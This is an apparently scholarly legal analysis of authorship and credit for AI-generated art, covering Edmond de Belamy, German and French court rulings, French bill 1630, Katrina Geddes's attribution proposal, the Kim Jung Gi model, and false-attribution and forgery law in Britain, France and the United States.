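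Supporters of prompting point out that Jackson Pollock did not control every drip of paint. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that chance is no obstacle if the artist directs it. Pollock chose the colours and layers, and Cámara Águila adds that the painter moved his own arm. The comparison therefore supports authorship for users who visibly steered the result, but not for those who just kept generating images until they liked one.

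The test's weak point is that it relies so heavily on the picture. A generator fills in whatever the user leaves open, and its details can be as distinctive as any a person would choose. A judge looking at a picture of a violet sheep cannot tell whether the color came from the user or the generator.

### Putting Edmond through the test

*Edmond de Belamy* shows how the test works, because so much is known about how Obvious made it.

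Obvious assembled its training portraits before generation. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier accept that early choices such as building a collection of images may be creative, and this choice affected the result, since Edmond looks like an old portrait. But it contributed a genre and a rough period, which anyone may use, and Barrat's scraper sorted the images by genre.

Obvious had little to direct during generation, because the program worked from random numbers. Nobody told it to blur the sitter's features or add a white collar. Obvious could adjust the training settings, but those are technical decisions unless something personal appears in the picture as a result.

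After generation, Obvious picked the image, had it printed on canvas and signed it with the GAN formula. Picking it is not enough for authorship. The signature is the group's best argument, because it is a deliberate, visible choice and a joke about authorship. But signing with a formula is an idea, which others can also use, and the formula came from Goodfellow's work.

The interchangeability check also counts against Obvious. Tom White, who had no part in the project, produced near-copies of Edmond, which is very strong evidence that the portrait's look did not depend on who ran the software.

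Edmond is therefore probably a synthetic output. If so, Obvious has no right of attribution in the image, and the auction houses that used the group's name were following trade custom. A French judge who treated the canvas, signature and image together as conceptual art might disagree, though French scholars still debate whether copyright covers ready-mades, the ordinary objects that Marcel Duchamp presented as art. Even if the judge found that copyright applied, the authors would be the group's three members as individuals.

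If one of the three had repainted the face and placed the sitter in an invented room, those modest changes alone could have made the picture a hybrid work.

### Prompts and drafts as evidence

Few makers of AI pictures leave as public a trail as Obvious did, so disputes often depend on what the claimant can prove. Under French law, the claimant must be the author of an original work. Courts presume that the person under whose name a work appeared is its author, unless someone proves otherwise, but they never presume that the work is original.

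Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier suggest shifting the burden of proof in two steps. First, anyone who says a machine made the work must produce concrete signs of it. If they do, the person claiming rights in the work must explain which of the visible choices were human. Two German cases show how this works in practice.

In December 2025 a Frankfurt court considered song lyrics set to AI-generated music. The opponent's expert thought it highly probable that AI had written the words too, citing breaks in logic and a formulaic style. The court was unconvinced, noting that lyrics can break with logic for artistic reasons. The claimant swore that she had written the lyrics without AI, which was sufficient in urgent proceedings, and she won.

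In April 2026 the Düsseldorf court of appeal considered a picture of a dog under water. The judges told the claimant at the hearing that the picture looked computer-generated. He did not give even an outline of the creative decisions he had made, and he lost.

Drafts, intermediate versions, file metadata and a log of prompts would have given him some evidence of what he contributed. Such evidence is limited, because people can alter metadata and a log can record hundreds of decisions that had no visible effect on the picture. Origin labels under EU law help even less, since they show that a machine was involved but not what the person contributed.

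Several organisations that answered the French consultation wanted creators to keep their prompts and drafts, but lawmakers cannot make copyright depend on such records. Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, which critics also cite against Britain's assertion rule, bans formalities for both having and exercising an author's rights. The right begins when the author creates the work, though a court can ask for the records as evidence in a dispute.

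Since October 2023 VG Wort, a German collecting society for writers, has required authors who register a text to confirm that it contains no AI-generated passages. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier accept such a declaration as evidence but would object if copyright, or even payment, depended on it. They have the same concern about a proposal in a French National Assembly report to certify hybrid works, under which authors who made false declarations would lose the benefit of their copyright.

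If judges or platforms come to expect prompt logs, an illustrator who never kept any will be worse off, even though the Convention bans formalities. This is why Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier want courts to accept reasonable proof. The ban also covers only how a country treats works from other member countries. The United States still requires American works to be registered before anyone can sue for infringement.

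The more important limit for records of sources is that the ban only prevents states from placing conditions on authors' rights. Requiring an AI developer to list its training data is not such a condition, but a rule that illustrators lose copyright in their own hybrid works unless they list every source would be.

### The output's author and the source artists

A synthetic output has no author, but the source artists still have authorship of their own works. Discussions of credit for AI art often confuse these two points.

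Neubauer and colleagues cite a Hamburg case to show that leaving out a credit in Germany can double the licence fee owed, but they call such remedies unsuitable for AI-generated works, "since there is no face to name". That is true of the output, but the painters and photographers whose work is in the training data do have names. An illustrator whose drawing went into a training set can still demand a credit when a magazine prints that drawing. If a generator reproduces a recognisable part of it, the output's lack of an author does not defeat the illustrator's claim against the user. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier treat protecting an output and protecting others against it as separate problems, and they would extend the second kind of protection to some highly individual styles.

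It is also a mistake to treat the source artists as authors of the output. The painters behind Edmond, for example, influenced it but are not its joint authors. The British government received 3,465 written answers on how to reform the law on computer-generated works, and a common theme was that creators should have a share of the rights when a model was trained on their work. There may be good reasons to pay them, other than authorship.

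The experiment by Epstein and colleagues, in which the "crowd" came last, applies only to the first question because it concerned the finished artwork. Someone could agree with that ranking and still think every member of the crowd deserves credit on their own pictures.

Under Ukraine's law, the right in a generated object arises only if its maker respected the rights in any protected works used to generate it. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier think this condition is unworkable because developers train systems on millions of works. Almost any protected work might therefore count as used, and lawful exploitation of the output could become practically impossible. An artist who wanted to rely on the condition would have to prove that a particular work was used, even if nobody disputed who made it.

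## Crediting source artists on an AI-generated image

Whether a source artist can demand a credit on a generated image currently depends on how visibly the image resembles the artist's work. A request for the Joker may produce a near-copy of a film image of Joaquin Phoenix in the part. A request for a street scene in the style of a living illustrator may produce a picture that resembles the illustrator's work in general but matches no single drawing. Most generated pictures resemble no particular person's work, although millions of people's pictures were used in training. Much of European law already calls for a credit in the Joker case, but rarely for a borrowed style and never for a small contribution to training.

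### A recognisable work

A film of a novel has to credit the novelist as long as something recognisable from the book survives, and the same rule applies to AI-generated images. The EU's Court of Justice clarified what counts as recognisable in *Mio/Konektra*, a pair of furniture cases. A later object infringes if it repeats, in recognisable form, elements that express the earlier author's creative choices. Repeating one small part can be enough, but a general likeness isn't, because the court refused to adopt the "overall impression" test from design law.

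Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling in July 2026 and, as Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier describe, refined it. Judges look at the new object as a whole and ask whether the borrowed elements are still perceptible in it or have faded. A face copied line for line from an illustration might therefore infringe in a portrait but not in a crowd of two hundred. The rulings don't specify whose perception counts. An illustrator's colleagues will spot a borrowed figure that most viewers miss, and one suggestion is that courts adopt the viewpoint of the work's intended audience.

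In France, whoever publishes a picture that passes this test must credit the artist and pay compensation for copying without permission. In Britain, artists have the right to be credited only if they have already asserted it. American artists have no federal right to a credit on a reproduction, so they would have to sue over the copying.

The user of an image generator may owe a credit to an artist they have never heard of. French courts do not accept ignorance as a defence to a civil claim, and once the artist has shown the resemblance, the person who published the picture has to show that it arose independently. A painter can try to do that by proving that they had no access to the earlier work, but a generator's user can't, because what matters is what the model learned from, and the user can't see the training data. The problem is smaller for famous works. Generators most readily reproduce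 pictures that appeared many times in training under the same label, such as Banksy's stencil of a girl with a balloon, and plenty of people can name the artist.

The company that runs the generator may be liable too. In the leading German case, GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA had found that ChatGPT would reproduce its members' lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes slightly altered, when asked for something as simple as the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in GEMA's favour (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The judges compared the lyrics with the outputs and concluded, without needing to see the training data, that the model had memorised the lyrics. They held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it controlled the process.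 According to the headnote in the Bavarian state database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not through a simple prompt.

By the same reasoning, if an image generator returns a known drawing in answer to a plain request, the company behind it could also be the one that owes the illustrator a credit. The Munich case does not establish this. GEMA asked the court to stop the copying, award damages and order OpenAI to disclose its use of the lyrics and the revenue from them. Its complaint about names was that ChatGPT had given songwriters unwanted credit for altered lyrics, and this was the only claim the court dismissed.

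The ruling was still under appeal when the same court decided a second GEMA case on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. The second ruling is not final either. The defendant was Suno, whose system generates songs, and the six works included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four infringements: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which loses detail but still holds the picture or the song. An English court had reached the opposite view about an image generator in November 2025, in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

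The two courts disagree about whether a model contains copies, but that question matters more for payment than for credit. Credit belongs on something the public sees. If a protected drawing is recognisable in a published picture, the artist's claim to be named does not depend on how the model stored the drawing.

### A style

Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier agree with the common legal view that copyright does not protect style, but they say "style" can mean several things. It can mean a method, such as wrapping buildings in cloth. In 1987 a Paris court refused to give the artist Christo rights over wrapped objects as a family of forms. It can also mean a school, such as cubism, which another Paris court held in 1998 belongs to everyone, although it came from Picasso's creative intuition. Finally, it can mean one author's personal hand, which they call the *style-empreinte*, or style as imprint.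 They believe copyright can protect this last kind when it takes shape in identifiable expressive elements.

French courts have sometimes referred to style when deciding whether existing works were original. In 1970 the Court of Cassation found a work by the guitarist Manitas de Plata original because of the temperament and personal style with which he treated it. In 2014 the Paris court of appeal recognised a "Harcourt style" in the portraits of the Harcourt photographic studios. Neither ruling stopped anyone from making new works in the same manner.

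The imprint is easiest to see in characters and invented worlds. In March 2025, ChatGPT users posted many family photographs and news pictures redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier argue that these pictures copied protected expression, pointing to the soft colours, the proportions of eyes and bodies, and settings such as alleys, old trains and vintage radios. If they are right, French law would require crediting Hayao Miyazaki and the other individuals who created the films, rather than the studio, because a company cannot hold moral rights.

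In the United States, *The New Art Forgers*, by the law professor Katrina Geddes, treats the same pictures as imitations of a style, which anyone may make. American critics of the imprint idea argue that a manner visible only across a series of works is too abstract to be expression. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier reply that such a pattern is concrete, and that copyright already protects characters, which people also recognise from one work to the next. An imitator could still work in the same genre and would only have to avoid the specific elements that show the other artist's imprint.

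The reply works well for characters but less well for their Ghibli list. Anyone may use soft colours or draw an old train, so the claim has to rest on how the pictures combine these features. The two scholars reject the American *Blurred Lines* ruling, which found that a pop song infringed an earlier one because they shared a groove and atmosphere. They also concede that the protected imprint is less a matter of style than of expression. For credit, then, the category adds little to the rule on recognisable works. Illustrators can ask for a credit when their characters turn up in an output but not when only their way of drawing does, and judges will disagree about pictures in between.

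An illustrator in France who has lost on copyright can still sue for parasitism, the civil wrong of following in someone's wake to profit from their reputation, skill or investment. In March 2026 the Court of Cassation held that selling a €149 imitation of a €5,000 watch could be parasitism, even though the two watches had different buyers. The claimant must show an identified economic value of their own, which favours artists who are already well known. The remedy is damages, and the risk of a claim may even discourage sellers from crediting artists. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier regard the words "in the manner of" a named artist as evidence that the imitator meant to follow in that artist's wake, so a seller who names the illustrator behind a generated picture could be giving the illustrator evidence for a claim.

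Artists have tried to protect their styles through American trade dress law, the part of trademark law that protects a look buyers use to identify a product's source. Andy Warhol's estate failed with such a claim in 1988, but a New York court accepted one in 1992 for the Israeli painter Tarkay. Geddes does not want these claims to succeed more often. Trade dress protection has no fixed end, and because it depends on continued commercial use, it would reward artists for never changing how they paint.

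Members of the public sometimes credit source artists even though the law does not require it. On TikTok, people post family photographs that ChatGPT has turned into nostalgic watercolours, and some commenters list children's illustrators whose work the pictures resemble, such as Jan Brett. Geddes considers this unpaid work a poor long-term substitute for a legal duty to credit artists.

### One contribution among millions

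An artist whose pictures were a tiny part of the training data, and whose work nobody can recognize in the output, has no claim to a credit. Such an artist counts only as an influence, like the painters whose portraits were used to train the model behind *Edmond de Belamy*. Only new legislation could change this, and proposals in France and the United States take different approaches.

### French bill 1630

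On 12 September 2023, eight members of the French National Assembly tabled *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'intelligence artificielle par le droit d'auteur* (Vuilletet, Pitollat and colleagues, 2023), a bill with four short articles. It went to the cultural affairs committee and never became law, but it ties together credit, ownership and payment more tightly than most proposals do.

Article 1 would have required authors' permission before a company fed protected works into an AI system. Article 3 would have required every AI-generated work to carry the words "œuvre générée par IA" (AI-generated work) and the names of the authors whose works led to it. Under Article 2, the rights in a work that a system created without direct human intervention would have belonged solely to the authors whose works made it possible, or to their successors. Collecting societies could have managed the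 rights and collected the money. If nobody could determine a generated work's sources, Article 4 would have taxed the company running the system for the benefit of the collecting body. The government would have set the rate and the base by decree.

*Initiatives to regulate AI in relation to audiovisual communication and copyright* (Blocman, 2023) translates Article 2 as giving the rights to authors who "authorised the creation" of the work. The French verb, *permettre*, can mean "to allow", but its subject here is the works, which made the output possible whether or not anyone gave permission. The French text would therefore have given the rights to everyone whose work contributed, not only to artists who agreed to training, as Blocman's translation implies.

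The bill's main weakness is that it never defines a contribution. Every picture in a model's training data slightly changes the parameters, so each one arguably "led to" every output. Read literally, Article 3 would have put the name of every painter in Obvious's collection of 15,000 portraits on *Edmond de Belamy*. It also applied to hybrid works, so an illustrator who used a generator for a background would have needed a similar list. The bill does not specify who had to attach the names or what would happen if they didn't.

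Article 2 would have made the list matter even more, because the people named would also have owned any fully synthetic output. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier would leave such outputs in the public domain, whereas the bill would have given them to people who had made only the source works. The sponsors might answer that ownership was only a means of getting money to artists, and in their preamble they do complain of works "swallowed by an algorithm". But joint ownership among thousands of strangers is an awkward way to do that, even with a collecting society as intermediary, and the law could require payment to artists without making them owners.

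The tax was the cleverest part of the scheme, because it would have charged companies for not knowing their sources. A company that could name its sources would have had to share revenue with them instead. Whether this encouraged good records would have depended on the rate, which the bill left to a later decree. Paying a low tax would have cost less than keeping track of authors and paying them, while a high tax would have given companies a reason to name somebody, perhaps the wrong people.

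### A model with one source

Geddes makes a narrower proposal, asking the US Congress for a right of attribution that applies only to AI. Developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works in their training data in each output's metadata, which is information stored inside the image file that viewers do not normally see. She draws on the training-data summaries that EU law already requires. Her proposal would not change who owns the output or forbid anyone to imitate a style.

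Her main example is Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean illustrator famous for drawing vast, intricate scenes from memory in front of an audience. He died on 3 October 2022, aged 47. Three days later, a French developer known as 5you released a model trained on Gi's drawings that let anyone make pictures in his style. 5you invited people to use it and asked to be credited. Gi's fans were furious, and some sent death threats.

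Geddes doubts that 5you infringed copyright, as long as the outputs did not closely match any particular drawing. She identifies a different loss. People who have never heard of Gi will see the pictures and assume that the manner came from 5you, or from whoever typed the prompt. Over time the public will forget where it came from, and money that might have gone to his estate will go to others. (The opposite danger, that people will take the pictures for Gi's own, is a matter of false credit and calls for a different remedy.)

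Her remedy is a note in the metadata of every output, stating that a model trained on Gi's works generated the picture and that Gi did not endorse it. The note is easy to write in this example because there is one artist, the developer chose the drawings himself, and every output gets its look from them. Gi's death complicates the legal side. The American right of attribution ends when the artist dies, so a new right on the same pattern would have ended three days too early to help him. In France his heirs could exercise the right to his name forever, but only on drawings that are recognisably his.

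Even here the benefit is uncertain. Geddes expects that a note might prompt some people to commission the artist instead of using the model, but she offers no evidence of how many would. She also acknowledges that a likeness sells things whether or not a label explains it. The Museum of Modern Art's shop sells $96 earrings that a Spanish jewellery brand, working with Joan Miró's estate, based on a squiggle in one of his paintings. Telling buyers that Miró did not make the earrings doesn't make the squiggle less appealing. A line crediting Gi might similarly be good advertising for 5you's model. Metadata is also easy to remove, and most viewers would never open it.

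She thinks a credit would achieve almost nothing for Studio Ghibli. Everybody already knew the pictures imitated the studio's style, and nobody thought Miyazaki had drawn them. A label can't fix the complaint, which was that so many imitations made the films feel less special.

### One thousand images in two billion

Large image generators learn from many artists' work. If an illustrator has 1,000 pictures in a training set of two billion, those pictures make up one in two million, or 0.00005 per cent.

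A duty to name everybody would put this illustrator on a very long list. If every artist in the set had 1,000 pictures there, the list would contain two million names and, at 15 characters each, take up about 30 megabytes, many times the size of a typical picture file. A link to a list on the developer's website would solve the storage problem, but readers still couldn't tell from the list whether this illustrator mattered to this picture.

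Geddes considers limiting the duty with a threshold modelled on the credit rules of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union. Under those rules, the first writer of an original screenplay gets a credit for contributing more than 33 per cent of the final shooting script. By analogy, a developer might have to disclose a copyright owner whose works make up more than 50 per cent of the training data, which for our illustrator would mean more than a billion pictures.

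A 50 per cent rule can never name more than one copyright owner, since two owners cannot both supply more than half. The owner is also often not the artist. If a stock-photo agency trained a model on pictures whose copyright it had bought, the rule would credit the agency, not the photographers.

The threshold might not even catch 5you reliably. Geddes treats that model as trained exclusively on Gi's work, but hobbyists usually build such models by giving a general image generator some extra training on a small set of pictures. Suppose that the small set had 100 drawings and that the general model had learned from two billion images. The result then depends on which data the law counts:

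| Training data counted | Artist's share | Credit under a 50 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drawings by Gi, extra training only | 100% | Yes |
| The same drawings plus the general model's two billion images | 0.000005% | No |
| 1,000 pictures by one illustrator among two billion | 0.00005% | No |

Geddes asks whether the duty should extend to the data used to train earlier models, but does not answer. If it did, someone could avoid naming Gi by pointing to the billions of pictures in that data. Otherwise, a developer could split training into stages and disclose only the data from the last one.

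Her own objection to the threshold is more basic. She argues that a chatbot explaining a scholar's theory should name the scholar even if the scholar's writings were a tiny part of the training data, because that explanation depends on them entirely. When she talked with Anthropic's Claude, it explained contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, without mentioning Helen Nissenbaum, who devised it.

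An artist's share of the training data doesn't show how much their work influenced a particular picture. If a user types our illustrator's name and gets a picture in that style, the 1,000 images probably mattered a great deal, although they made up only one in two million of the training images. If another user asks for a tractor at dawn, the same images probably mattered hardly at all. The Hollywood rule avoids this problem because it measures how much a writer contributed to the finished script, whereas the proposed threshold measures how much of the training data came from an artist.

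Geddes concludes that it would be better to credit the sources of each output, which depends on whether anyone can measure influence. Using the prompt would avoid the need for measurement. When a user types an artist's name, the company already knows whom the user wanted to imitate and could write that name into the file. This would solve only part of the problem because, as Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier note, a prompt can call up an artist's character without naming the artist. It would still credit our illustrator in the case where a credit makes the most sense, without adding unnecessary credits to the picture of the tractor.

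### The source of the Nile

The best-known argument against a general duty to credit sources comes from a 2003 US Supreme Court decision. Dastar had edited a television series about the Second World War whose copyright had lapsed, and sold it as its own product. Twentieth Century Fox, the former copyright owner, argued that this misled buyers about the origin of the videos and so broke trademark law. The Court disagreed. Justice Scalia gave the example of someone selling copies of the film *Carmen Jones* after its copyright had expired. Under Fox's argument, the seller would presumably have to credit the studio; Oscar Hammerstein, who wrote the musical; Georges Bizet, who wrote the opera it was based on; and Prosper Mérimée, who wrote the story the opera was based on. Trademark law, Scalia wrote, does not require a search for "the source of the Nile and all its tributaries".

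Geddes accepts this and does not want Congress to overturn the decision. She points out that if copyright required artists to credit every inspiration, each painting of a sleeping woman might have to mention Manet, Titian and Giorgione. Some origins are also disputed, such as how much country music owes to African American musicians, and a court could hardly decide which credit is correct and order someone to print it.

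These worries have less force against AI developers. Scalia's chain is long because each work rests on an earlier one, but Geddes's duty would go back a single step. A developer would have to disclose the pictures it had copied, but not whatever had inspired their makers. There would be no dispute about origins either, since a developer would only need to establish whether a picture was in the training data. Developers would not have to search for anything they had never possessed, although those who discarded the artists' names when they collected the pictures would have to do some work to recover the names.

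Limiting the duty to AI answers the Court's argument about tracing sources backwards, but it does not reduce the number of sources to credit. *Carmen Jones*, at the end of a chain of adaptations, needs four credits, while a generator draws directly on the work of two million people.

The Court also feared that a producer might be sued for omitting a name, or for including it if the credit seemed to imply approval. Geddes's line stating that the artist did not endorse the picture deals with that fairly well. Another concern, raised by the US government in the same case, was that trademark law has no end date and would give authors a perpetual right against uncredited copying. Geddes limits her duty to copyrighted works, so it would end when copyright does, and most of the painters behind *Edmond de Belamy* would go unnamed. A French lawyer would see that as a defect, because the right to be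 credited is perpetual in French law.

### When everyone gets a credit

A credit is worth less when many people share it, which is partly why the Writers Guild limits how many writers can rewrite a script. Our illustrator would get no commissions from being listed among two million names, because no client would read a list that long.

Open-source software has tried something similar for decades. Most of its licences let anyone reuse the code if they keep the authors' names with it. A modern product may contain code from many projects, and Geddes cites the lawyer Kate Downing, who describes notices tens of thousands of pages long. Some companies find it easier to hand over all the source code than to compile the notices. Developers once hoped that employers would see their names, but employers now look elsewhere for evidence of skill. Downing argues that more programmers would give up the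 condition if they knew how much trouble it caused.

This is one lawyer's account, but it is good evidence that long lists fail as publicity. A list too long to read can still be searchable, so a programmer who suspects that a company has used their code can look for their own name. Artists could do the same with a list of training data. That would be useful to them, but it wouldn't do much to inform the public, which is what a credit is for.

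Crediting is also easier for software, because each notice refers to code in the product, which someone can check. A list of two million artists attached to one AI-generated image would be much vaguer about what each artist contributed, and most of them would have contributed almost nothing to that image.

### Why human imitators owe no credit

People learn by imitation without having to name their teachers. Geddes tests her proposal by imagining that Gi had an assistant, Inok, who learned his style by watching him work for years. After Gi dies, Inok paints new scenes in that style without copying any of Gi's drawings, and sells them in countries where nobody has heard of Gi. Geddes finds it much less obvious that Inok must credit Gi than that you must credit him on an AI-generated image. She attributes the difference to a bias in favour of physical skill and labour.

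If it is only a bias, the case for a special duty on AI is weak, because the loss is the same. Inok's customers will also think the manner is hers, and Gi will still be forgotten. A more practical defence of the duty is that a company can list the files it used, while a painter can't list everything they have looked at. This works for a large company with a large training set, but it doesn't distinguish Inok from 5you, because Inok knows whom she is imitating and could put Gi's name on the back of every canvas with less effort than 5you would need to add it to every file.

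Another difference is that 5you had to copy Gi's drawings to train the model, whereas Inok only had to look at them. A credit might be fair compensation for that copying. But if copying is the reason for the credit, the developer owes something whenever it trains on a picture, whatever the outputs look like, and it's not clear why it should repay the artist with a credit on someone else's picture of a tractor.

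Scale is the most convincing difference between a human imitator and the model. The difficulty of Gi's style used to protect it, because very few people could draw that way, and those who could needed years to learn and hours for each picture. Inok would add one slow competitor, whereas 5you's model let anyone make such pictures in seconds. On this view, the law could leave human imitators alone because they were few, much as it can leave alone people who copy out a book by hand.

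An argument from scale would justify requiring anyone who releases a model built to imitate one artist's style to credit that artist, even if the person is a lone hobbyist like 5you. It gives much less support to crediting an illustrator who made 1,000 of the two billion pictures in a training set, unless users type that illustrator's name in their prompts.

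## Refusing credit for work one did not make

Some people will mistake pictures from 5you's model for Kim Jung Gi's own drawings, or a seller will tell them Kim drew them. The remedy is the right to refuse a false credit, the reverse of the right to be named. This right doesn't depend on who made the picture, or whether anyone did, so it should carry over to AI-generated art more easily than any other right in this field.

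### The British, American and French rules

British law states the right most clearly. Section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives "a person" the right not to have an artistic work falsely attributed to them as author. Even someone who has never made art can use section 84, whereas the right to be named, in Chapter IV of the Act, belongs only to the author of a copyright work. Parliament excluded computer-generated works from the right to be named but not from section 84.

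A false credit can be express or implied. Anyone who issues copies carrying it, or exhibits the picture with it, infringes the right even if they believed the credit was true. Dealers infringe only if they knew or had reason to believe it was false. The right lasts for 20 years after the person's death, so Gi's estate could use it in Britain until 2042.

The American version, in the Visual Artists Rights Act (VARA), is much weaker. It lets artists stop the use of their names on a "work of visual art" they did not create, but the fake has to meet the same narrow definition as a genuine work. As Geddes points out, this leaves artists with no claim over mass-produced pictures. The definition also excludes anything that copyright doesn't protect, which in American law includes pictures that a machine made on its own. VARA therefore probably wouldn't cover a synthetic output with a forged signature,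 even as a single print on canvas, though it would be easier to stop a forger who painted the fake by hand.

In France, the author's right to respect for their name is an awkward basis for refusing credit for someone else's work, because it protects authors through the works they made. Ordinary civil law also lets anyone object to the misuse of their name, and a criminal law of 9 February 1895 punishes forged signatures on art. *Faux artistiques* (De Mascureau, 2026) traces the 1895 law to a fake Corot that deceived Alexandre Dumas *fils*.

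The 1895 law covers only paintings, sculptures, drawings, engravings and music. The artist's work must still be in copyright, and the fake must carry a forged signature. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine of €75,000. An official report published on Vie publique, a French government website, found that courts rarely apply the law.

On 4 December 2026 the National Assembly adopted a bill to reform the law of 9 February 1895, according to LCP's *Des faux Corot aux arnaques à l’IA* (2026). The Senate had passed its version in March 2023. That text, in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi portant réforme de la loi du 9 février 1895* (2024), would punish anyone who makes or alters an artwork, "by any means", to deceive others about who created it, and anyone who knowingly passes on such a fake, even for free. The penalty would rise to five years in prison and a €375,000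 fine, or ten years and €1 million for an organised gang.

According to the Sénat's *Les fraudes en matière artistique* (2023), the new offence would not require a signature, a sale or even an identified artist. Copying and parody would remain lawful unless the maker tried to pass the work off as something else. The senators wanted to cover kinds of art that don't exist yet, and expected malicious use of AI to increase fraud.

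### The trial of Han van Meegeren

A famous forgery from the last century shows how little the picture itself can matter in deciding who made it. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren made *Christ at Emmaus* as Vermeer might have painted it under Caravaggio's influence, rather than copying an existing Vermeer. He used Vermeer's traditional colours, among other precautions, so the canvas would pass the five tests experts usually applied to seventeenth-century pictures. One expert called it "every inch a Vermeer", and a Rotterdam museum bought it for half a million guilders.

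In 1942, during the German occupation, van Meegeren sold another "Vermeer" to the Nazis. The Dutch authorities arrested him in 1945 for aiding the enemy and plundering the nation's cultural property, charges that carried the death penalty. He said in his defence that he had painted the picture himself. To prove it, he painted another "Vermeer" in front of court-appointed witnesses, using a seventeenth-century canvas, badger-hair brushes and baked resin to imitate the cracks in old paint. In November 1947 the Amsterdam Regional Court found him guilty of forgery and fraud and sentenced him to a year in prison, but he died before serving it.

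Critics continued to call *Christ at Emmaus* one of Vermeer's most moving works and begged the courts not to destroy it. The court did not have to decide whether they were right, or how much of Vermeer's style van Meegeren had copied, because selling the same canvas under his own name would not have been fraud.

Vermeer had been dead for more than 250 years, so the victims of the false credit were the buyers. A false credit can also harm the person named, and the law can protect either one without the other. Section 84 of Britain's copyright act protects the person named, while the French Senate's bill would protect the public record of who made what, even if no artist complains.

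### Four hundred pictures "by Hanuka"

In 2023 the New York illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style for sale as "Punks by Hanuka" on OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs, which are blockchain tokens that record who owns a digital item. Someone had made the images by giving an image generator his name and the word "cyberpunk". These details come from Video Highlight's *How Generative AI Could Replace Artists in Creative Industries*, machine-made notes on a Wall Street Journal podcast. Geddes quotes Hanuka's complaint that the sale "uses my identity in a way that I just can't control".

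Buyers could easily have been misled, because Hanuka and his twin brother Asaf have a genuine collection of 7,401 pictures, *Moodies by Hanuka*, on the same marketplace, OpenSea.

Hanuka would not need to show that the model had trained on his drawings, or that any image resembled a particular one. It also wouldn't matter whether the seller had done enough to count as the images' author. American law offers two relevant protections outside copyright. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, bans false statements in commerce that are likely to confuse buyers about where goods come from or who approved them. According to Bambauer and Woods's *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights* (2024), thirty-eight states also have a right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name, image or likeness, usually for financial gain.

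| Rule | What a claim or prosecution needs | "Punks by Hanuka" |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 84 | A false statement that a person made the work | Probably covered, for sales in Britain |
| US, VARA | The artist's name on a qualifying physical artwork | Not covered |
| US, trademark law | Likely confusion among buyers, in commerce | Probably covered |
| US, state rights of publicity | Unauthorised use of a name, usually for gain | Probably covered in many states |
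| France, 1895 law | A forged signature on one of five kinds of work | Doubtful |
| France, Senate's 2023 bill | Deception about who created an artwork | Covered |

The British answer is only "probably" because Parliament wrote section 84 for prints and galleries. The main offences concern a false credit "in or on" the picture, but this one was in the title of an online listing. The section also covers false credits in accompanying material, but only when connected with acts such as issuing copies or exhibiting the work in public. A court would have to accept that showing an image for sale on a website is one of those acts.

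Even a good claim can be slow to enforce. The author Jane Friedman found AI-generated books on Amazon that carried her name but that she had not written. Amazon declined to remove them because she had not registered her name as a trademark. It took them down after she went to the press.

### "In the style of"

According to the Center for Art Law (2023), thousands of AI-generated images copied the style of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist known for fantasy scenes, and people searched for his name more than 93,000 times while making images. He asked developers to leave living artists' work out of their models.

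Suppose a seller offers one of these pictures under the seller's own name as "a dragon in the style of Greg Rutkowski". The statement is true and implies that Rutkowski did not paint the dragon, so a right against false credit does not help him. The seller's use of his name in a prompt does not help him either, because a prompt is not a statement to the public about who made the picture. Midlibrary's *Asaf Hanuka style in Midjourney AI*, a catalogue page that lists Tomer's brother as a style for users of the image generator Midjourney, similarly uses a living artist's name as a label without crediting him with any picture he didn't make.

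A listing with "GREG RUTKOWSKI" in capitals and "style" in small grey letters might still be an implied statement that he painted the picture. A generated imitation of his signature in the corner might be one too, and a seller could leave it in without noticing.

The right to refuse credit must cover only names, signatures and other statements about who made a work. Artists might argue that a convincing imitation implies their authorship even without a name on it. The copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg observes that a handkerchief in Mondrian's manner can suggest "a Mondrian" to shoppers without his signature. But if resemblance alone counted as a false statement, the right would protect style, and Gi's assistant Inok could not sell her own paintings. With this limit, the right gives Rutkowski no control over training, no payment and no way to stop honest imitators.

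### When a true credit misleads

A duty to name source artists would put many more artists' names on pictures they did not make. As the Supreme Court feared in *Dastar*, even a true credit can suggest that the artist approved of the picture.

In 1948 Dmitri Shostakovich and other Soviet composers sued Twentieth Century-Fox over a film about Soviet espionage. The film used their music, which was in the public domain in the United States, and credited them by name. The composers argued that the public would assume they had agreed to the use, because people know living composers are paid for such uses. A New York court refused to stop the film. The judge thought a moral right might limit the use of public-domain music in the right case, but saw a conflict with everyone else's right to use it.

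The note that Geddes proposes for 5you's pictures might satisfy both sides. It could read:

> AI-generated image from a model trained on drawings by Kim Jung Gi, who neither made nor approved it.

Whether a correction prevents false attribution depends on whether readers notice it. In 1997 London's *Evening Standard* ran a spoof column headed "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", with a photograph of Clark, a politician famous for his real diaries. An introduction named the journalist who had written it. In *Clark v Associated Newspapers* (1998), the High Court still found false attribution, because many readers would see the heading and miss the journalist's name. To be effective, a correction had to be as bold and clear as the false statement.

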